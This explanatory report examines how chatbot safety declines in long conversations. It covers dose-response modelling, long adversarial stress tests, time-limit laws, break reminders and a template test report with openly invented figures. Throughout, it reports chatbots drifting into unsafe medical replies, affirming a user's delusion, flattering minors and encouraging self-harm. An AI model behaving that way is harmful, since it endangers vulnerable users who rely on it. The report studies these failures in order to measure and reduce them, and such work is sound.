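In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, the share of GPT-OSS-20B's medical replies that were safe fell from 90% at depth 1 (turn 1) to 46% at depth 11 (turn 6) and 28% at depth 101 (turn 51).

Suppose a tester had stopped at depth 11 and drawn a straight line through the two results. The line falls by 4.4 percentage points per message and reaches zero near depth 21, or turn 11, which would mean that every later reply is unsafe. Extended to depth 101, it gives a safe share of −350%.

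Choosing a curve that can't go below zero doesn't solve the problem. All the curves in this table pass exactly through the first two results.

| Curve | Predicted safe share at depth 101 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Below zero |
| Exponential (the same proportion lost with each message) | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic (the same number of points lost each time depth doubles) | 5% |
| Power (the same proportion lost each time depth doubles) | 25% |
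| Measured result | 28% |

The power curve comes close, but the first two results alone gave no reason to choose it. The third result doesn't settle what happens at greater depths either. At depth 1,001, the power curve predicts 13% safe replies, while a curve that levels off predicts 28%. Depth 1,001 is about 500 turns, a tenth of the length of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT.

These percentages also can't be used as a survival curve, because the test continued after unsafe replies and later replies in the same conversation could be safe. The share of conversations with no unsafe reply by turn 51 is at most 28%, and probably much lower.

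Extrapolation can also make a chatbot look too safe. If failures begin only once the system prompt has dropped out of the context window, the results will be flat until then, and a line fitted to them will not predict the later failures. The only reliable remedy is to test at the lengths that matter, including some close to the longest conversations people have.

### Benchmark dose modelling

Toxicologists have a standard single-figure summary of a fitted curve, the benchmark dose. It is the estimated dose at which risk rises by a chosen small amount. They also calculate its lower confidence limit, which shows how low that dose could plausibly be and usually becomes the starting point for setting a safety standard. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) explains the method, and *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*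 (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the version that the European Food Safety Authority uses.

Both bodies prefer it to the older practice of using the highest dose at which a study found no significant harm. That practice rewards weak studies, because a study with few animals is less likely to detect harm and so tends to find a higher "safe" dose. In the simulations and re-analyses that EPA cites, doses with no detected effect raised the rate of harm by 5–20% on average. A company would make the same mistake if it ran 20 conversations of 50 turns, saw no failures and declared 50 turns safe.

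The chosen increase is usually an extra risk:

extra risk = (risk with exposure − risk without it) ÷ (1 − risk without it)

If 10% of people become lonelier over a year without a chatbot and 19% do with heavy use, the extra risk is 0.09 ÷ 0.90, or 10%. This means that heavy use would make a tenth of the people who otherwise wouldn't have become lonelier do so.

The EPA recommends always reporting the dose for a 10% extra risk in animal studies, so that chemicals can be compared. It says human studies often use 1%, and it allows a lower figure for severe effects and a higher one for early warning signs. Neither 10% nor 1% is a judgement about what risk is acceptable. For a service with a million heavy users, a 1% extra risk of psychosis would mean up to 10,000 additional cases.

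The choice of risk level can reverse a comparison between chatbots. Assuming no risk without exposure, the steady chatbot reaches a 1% extra risk at turn 11 and the drifting one at turn 14. But the drifting chatbot reaches 10% first, at turn 46, compared with turn 106 for the steady one. Developers should therefore choose the level before they see the results, and preferably publish the whole curve.

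Suppose a developer runs 200 conversations of up to 50 turns and ten of them fail, at turn 25 on average. If the hazard is constant, it is about 0.1% per turn, and the benchmark for a 5% extra risk is 50 turns. But with only ten failures, the true hazard could plausibly be 0.17%, so the lower limit on the benchmark is 29 turns. If 100 of 2,000 conversations failed instead, the benchmark would still be 50 turns, but the lower limit would rise to 42. More data at the same failure rate therefore raises the lower limit, which is the opposite of its effect under the older practice.

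This lower limit accounts for chance but assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the turn number, ten failures in the same test would still put the 5% benchmark at about 50 turns. But the benchmark for a 1% extra risk would be about ten turns under the constant-hazard model and about 22 under the rising-hazard model. The timing of the failures could show which model is better, but ten are too few to settle it. More and colleagues recommend averaging over many models, with more weight on those that fit better, so that the final range also reflects uncertainty about which model is right.

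More and colleagues warn that the range will be too narrow if researchers ignore similarities between related results, such as those from one litter of animals or one simulated user. If the 200 conversations came from only 20 user profiles, and results within each profile had a correlation of 0.3, the conversations would provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. Scaling down the numbers of both failures and conversations, a kind of simple correction that EPA mentions, would lower the limit from 29 turns to about 18.

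The estimate also depends on which conversation lengths are tested. More and colleagues explain that if every dose produces roughly the same high response, the benchmark lies somewhere below the lowest dose and can't be located from the data. For GPT-OSS-20B's medical replies, a 10% extra risk relative to turn 1 means an unsafe share of 19%. A straight line between the results at turns 1 and 6 reaches 19% at about turn 2. A study that tested only turns 1, 6 and 51 would have little evidence about where the curve crossed 19%.

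According to More and colleagues, the method could apply outside toxicology if the response keeps moving in one direction as the dose rises and the harm is a change from a background level. Cumulative risk always meets the first condition, but loneliness, sleep and well-being may not.

### Screen time and the inverted U

Przybylski and Weinstein made the best-known claim of an inverted U in digital media in *A large-scale test of the Goldilocks hypothesis* (2017). They analysed answers from 120,115 English adolescents about their well-being and how long they spent watching television, playing games, and using computers and smartphones. They expected a "sweet spot" in which moderate use would do no harm and might help teenagers make friends and learn skills, while heavy use would get in the way of other activities.

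They found that well-being tended to be highest at moderate levels of use. Tanya Lewis reported in Scientific American that the peak was around one to two hours a day during the week and longer at weekends, depending on the kind of screen. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Moderate amounts of screen time may not be bad for teenagers*, Przybylski said that digital technology "is not intrinsically harmful" unless teenagers overuse it or it interferes with schoolwork or afterschool activities.

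Przybylski and Weinstein registered their analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't pick the most interesting curve afterwards, and their sample was large enough to detect a slight bend. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre praised the study's openness and noted that the negative effects were quite weak compared with those of other factors, such as a good night's sleep.

But teenagers chose their own screen time, so confounding could produce the curve if those at both extremes were already unhappier for other reasons. The left-hand end is especially uncertain because very few teenagers used no screens. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that 99.9% used them, which leaves only about 120 who did not. The answers were also self-reported, and errors in estimated hours can blur or shift a peak.

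An inverted U can also be an artifact of the equation used to fit the data. Przybylski and Weinstein reported a quadratic relationship, and a quadratic curve has to turn at some point even if the true relationship only levels off. Suppose that well-being rises by one point for each of the first two hours of daily use and then stays flat up to six hours. A quadratic curve fitted to the values at each whole hour from zero to six peaks at 4.2 hours and then falls by 0.4 points, although well-being never declines.

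To support an inverted U, researchers need to show that the outcome rises on one side of the peak and falls on the other, for example with a spline that estimates each slope separately. They also need enough heavy users to measure the fall. The randomised trial of warm and cold chatbots found a peak at moderate warmth. This evidence is more convincing in one respect, because people did not choose how warm their chatbot was, but it concerns intensity rather than time.

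If moderate chatbot use does help some people, a benchmark dose also needs a baseline other than zero use. Suppose 12% of people who never use a chatbot become lonelier over a year, compared with 10% of those who use one for 30 minutes a day, and the risk rises steadily above 30 minutes. A 10% extra risk then means a risk of 20.8% relative to non-users, but 19% relative to people at the safest level.

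Nutritionists have the same difficulty with vitamins and minerals, because both too little and too much cause harm. More and colleagues suggest comparing risk with the risk around a predefined exposure instead of at zero exposure, but they say more experience with the method is needed before they can give detailed guidance. For chatbots, the baseline should probably depend on the use. Zero is a natural baseline for flattery, which nobody needs, but people who rely on a chatbot for practical tasks may be worse off without it.

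## Turning results into limits, reminders and test reports

If a chatbot's failure rate rises from 1% at turn 10 to 5% at turn 100, its developer has to choose a response, which could range from running longer tests to restricting people's use. The more intrusive responses need stronger evidence.

| Action | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Test longer conversations before release | Usage logs that show how long real conversations last |
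| Intervene at a set depth, for example by repeating the chatbot's instructions or starting a fresh conversation | A failure curve for that model, and a test showing that the intervention lowers it |
| Limit people's time | Trials or natural experiments in which people with less access fare better |
| Monitor conversations after release | A classifier with known error rates, and a baseline for comparison |

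Tests with simulated users can justify longer testing or an intervention at turn 40. Those tests alone don't justify limiting how long people can use the chatbot, because starting a new conversation might fix its replies without making anyone stop using it.

When deciding how long a test should be, developers should consider the share of turns it would cover as well as the share of conversations. Suppose that 0.8% of conversations go past 200 turns and average 500, while the rest average ten. A test that stops at turn 200 covers 99.2% of conversations in full, but 17% of all turns come after turn 200.

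Whether an intervention helps depends on the shape of the curve. Starting a fresh conversation every 20 turns would cut the drifting chatbot's risk over 100 turns from 40% to 10%, provided nothing carried over, but would make no difference for the steady chatbot in the previous section. Restarting also discards anything the user has said about suicide, unless the company carries it forward in something like OpenAI's safety summaries.

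Companies that monitor conversations after release need to sample long ones deliberately. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has raised the failure rate in long conversations from 1% to 2%, a company needs about 2,300 long conversations with each version. If only 0.8% of conversations are that long, a random sample would need about 290,000 conversations per version to include enough long ones.

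### Laws that count hours

Several governments have based rules on time, which an app can measure without analysing anyone's messages. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a section of the state's law on AI companions, requires a notice for users of all ages at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. The notice must say that the user is not communicating with a human, but it doesn't have to suggest a break.

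California's SB 243 sets the same interval, but only for users the company knows are minors. The reminder must tell them to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human (California Legislature, *CA SB243*). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists both laws as already in effect, along with one in Hawaii. Laws in nine other states take effect in 2027, and some of the 12 require repeated notices in long conversations.

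California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that companion chatbots must by default limit under-18s to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, though parents can adjust the settings. Adults could face these limits too, because companies must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*.

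SB 1119 also amends the section of California law that contains the three-hour reminder, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026). Companies should therefore work from the amended section rather than SB 243 as passed.

China's rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants, customer service or educational tools. The draft required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The final version is milder. It requires providers to remind users every two hours to pay attention to how long they have been using the service (City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). A message such as "You have been chatting for two hours" would probably meet this requirement.

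Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among providers' duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the full text of the rules it applies to all users.

| Rule | Users | Time | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | All ages | Every 3 hours | Notice that the chatbot is not human | In force |
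| California's SB 243 | Known minors | Every 3 hours | Reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | In force; SB 1119 amends the section |
| California's SB 1119 | Under 18 | 1 hour continuous, 2 hours a day | Default limit on use | Signed 10 September 2026 |
| China's interim measures | All ages | Every 2 hours | Reminder to watch time spent | In force since 15 July 2026 |

Neither New York's section on notices nor the Chinese measures define how long a pause must be to interrupt continuous use. If ten minutes is enough, someone could talk to a chatbot for most of the night, taking ten-minute breaks, and never see a timed reminder.

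### What the chosen hours rest on

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York Assembly member Alex Bores argued that people who know they are talking to an AI may still start to treat it as human, and that interrupting them with a notice can disrupt their growing attachment. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why New York's notices should come after three hours rather than one. The Chinese measures don't give a reason for choosing two hours either.

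The trials described earlier can't show whether harm begins after one hour, two or three, because most of them involved well under an hour of chatbot use a day. California's SB 243 uses the same interval as New York's earlier law, but this agreement isn't independent evidence for the interval, since California's legislature may have followed New York's.

Hours are also a poor measure of conversation depth. Three hours is about 50 turns at Allan Brooks's pace but about 263 at the faster pace of the mental health chatbot experiment. In the long adversarial tests by Salmani and Lewis, at least two-thirds of the measured decline in safe replies had happened by turn 6. A user would reach that turn in four minutes at the faster pace and 22 minutes at Brooks's. A three-hour reminder would come far too late to prevent that kind of decline, though it could still help someone who has lost track of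 time.

If New York's rule had applied to Brooks, he would have seen about five notices in a 14-hour day of continuous use, or roughly 100 over three weeks. But his delusion was about mathematics, so a notice that ChatGPT was not human would not have contradicted it. A suggestion to stop and sleep might at least have been relevant.

### Evidence on break reminders

Online gambling sites have used similar messages for years. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared two versions of a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games, using 800,000 sessions for each. One version was plain, and the other added information about how other people gamble and common mistaken beliefs about gambling. After the plain message, 0.67% of gamblers stopped playing, compared with 1.39% after the fuller one.

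The fuller message doubled the effect, but it produced only one more stop for every 139 messages. Every group in the comparison received a message, so some of those people might have stopped anyway. Chatbot users aren't losing money as they chat and may respond differently. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a brief pop-up will end many long sessions, and to test the wording as well as the timing.

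OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* quotes the company as planning to "keep tuning when and how they show up". It also reports that OpenAI measures success by return visits rather than session length. A reminder could therefore look successful if it split a two-hour session into four half-hour ones, even though the total time was the same.

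A company could test its reminders by randomly assigning users to see one after 30 minutes, one hour or two hours, or not at all. Suppose 10% of people would normally leave within ten minutes of reaching one of these times. Detecting a rise to 12% would take about 3,800 people per group, which is few for a large service. The company should also measure total use over the following week, because people may return after the reminder. It should also survey some users about sleep and loneliness.

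### Grounding prompts over 12 turns

Reminders can also target the chatbot. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a pilot study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They ran 27 conversations of 12 turns each, three with each of nine simulated users. Each user had one conversation with periodic grounding, one with a single framing that gave the chatbot a safety-minded persona, and one with no intervention. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 rated, from −1 to 4, how far the chatbot confirmed unsupported beliefs.

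| Comparison | Difference in score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic grounding against no intervention | 0.55 lower | 0.32 to 0.73 lower | 0.0078 |
| Periodic grounding against one-time framing | 0.03 lower | 0.20 lower to 0.18 higher | 0.84 |

The benefit of grounding over no intervention was fairly consistent. With nine pairs, the test considers 512 possible combinations of plus and minus signs, and the p-value of 0.0078 corresponds to four of them. That value can arise only if the score fell for eight of the nine simulated users and, for the ninth, stayed the same or rose by no more than the smallest of those falls.

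Nine simulated users are too few to represent the range of real ones. If grounding backfired with one in ten people, a random sample of nine would have a 39% chance of including none of them. The automated graders may also have detected which method the chatbot was using. A classifier that saw only the chatbot's words identified the condition in 15 of the 27 conversations, compared with about nine expected from guessing.

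The pilot can't show whether grounding needs repeating. Twelve turns would have taken Brooks about 43 minutes, and a single instruction may work well for that long but lose its influence by turn 100. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate at turn 100 from a 3% rate would take about 1,500 conversations per condition. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the method has clinical benefit or is ready for use.

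### The case against fixed limits

A limit restricts all heavy users, even though most of them may come to no harm. In the earlier example, where heavy use endangered only a vulnerable 1%, a company would have to restrict about 500 heavy users to prevent one case. Some of the others might be disabled people who rely on a chatbot to write, or students preparing for an exam. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for parental controls and targeted safeguards that address documented harms without depriving children of useful tools.

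A strict time limit can also cut someone off in a crisis. Under a one-hour limit, a teenager who begins to describe a suicide plan after 58 minutes has two minutes left. Losing access can also upset some people deeply. In July 2026 China's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down personas that users had created, with ten days' notice. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes users mourning personas modelled on dead relatives. A permanent loss is much worse than a nightly limit, but their reaction suggests that companies should be careful about how they end a conversation with someone deeply attached.

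Time may also be the wrong thing to limit. In Johnson and Huo's reanalysis of harmed users' logs, earlier undesirable content predicted the next undesirable reply, while conversation length had no detectable independent effect. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes a state law, effective from 1 January 2027, that prohibits companion chatbots from flattering under-18s or claiming to have emotions, among other behaviours. In the terms used here, the law limits intensity rather than exposure. It is harder to enforce than a time limit, and a policy analyst quoted in the article questions where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

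Parents can understand fixed limits, regulators can check them, and companies can apply them without searching private messages for signs of distress. These limits also suit harms caused by the time spent talking. Someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours after midnight loses a night's sleep, even if the conversation is calm and accurate.

### Limits that depend on risk signals

Companies can apply stricter limits only to people who show signs of danger, such as a week of all-night sessions or messages that suggest mania. In the earlier example, 1,000 of every 100,000 heavy users are vulnerable. Suppose a system flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and a limit lowers a vulnerable person's risk from 20% to 0.1%.

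| | Limit for everyone | Limit for flagged users |
|---|---|---|
| People restricted | 100,000 | 5,750 |
| Cases prevented | 199 | 159 |
| People restricted per case prevented | 503 | 36 |

The targeted limit prevents 80% as many cases while restricting about 6% as many people. But it misses 200 vulnerable users and requires the company to monitor everyone. The example assumes a fairly accurate classifier, and real ones may do much worse with rare conditions.

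Some laws already use risk signals. Tobey and colleagues explain that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon will require companies to escalate their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires an additional intervention if someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that SB 1119 requires a company to alert a child's parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

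A company could respond to a signal without cutting the user off. It could switch to a safer model, repeat its grounding instructions or put the user in touch with a person, and then suggest a break once the immediate danger has passed. For most adults, the current evidence supports reminders and targeted responses like these more than a fixed daily limit. An adjustable limit is easier to defend for children, because parents already set limits such as bedtimes without dose-response data.

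### A template for test reports

Regulators already ask for some figures on use. China's safety assessments must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Companies must carry out these assessments at certain points, including before launch and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Starting in July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they issue. Neither set of figures shows how a chatbot's replies change as a conversation gets longer.

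A one-page report could fill that gap. The model and all the results below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Juniper 3.1, the same version throughout |
| Test dates | 2–9 November 2026 |
| Interface | API with the app's system prompt; results may differ in the app |
| Memory | Off |
| Unit | Turns, averaging 210 words each |
| Simulated users | 400 profiles, one conversation each: 100 with delusional beliefs, 100 with suicidal thoughts, 100 lonely and 100 with no vulnerability |
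| Definition of failure | A reply that supports a delusion, encourages self-harm or discourages contact with other people |
| Grading | A language model graded every reply; two clinicians checked 300 |
| After a failure | The conversation continued |
| Depths tested | Turns 1 to 200 |
| Failure rate at turn 1 | 0.5% (95% interval 0.1–1.8%) |
| Failure rate at turn 10 | 1.0% (0.3–2.5%) |
| Failure rate at turn 50 | 3.0% (1.6–5.2%) |
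| Failure rate at turn 100 | 5.0% (3.1–7.6%) |
| Failure rate at turn 200 | 8.0% (5.5–11.1%) |
| At least one failure by turn 200 | 22% (18–26%) |
| Longest conversation tested | 200 turns in one day |
| Longest conversation in real use | 4,100 turns over 16 days |
| Real use beyond the tested depth | 0.8% of conversations go past turn 200; 17% of all turns come after it |
| Evidence on users' well-being | None |

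Juniper's failure rate clearly rises with depth, since the lower limit at turn 200 is well above the upper limit at turn 1. The company could add a benchmark dose, but it should also publish the rates at each depth so that others can fit their own curves. It should report each group of profiles separately as well. If all 32 failures at turn 200 came from simulated users with delusional beliefs, the failure rate for that group would be 32%, and the overall figure of 8% would badly understate their risk.

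The longest test is only 5% as long as the longest real conversation. The company can say that it tested Juniper to 200 turns with memory off, but not that the model is safe for long-term use. Its next test should go well beyond 200 turns, with memory on and sessions spread over several days.
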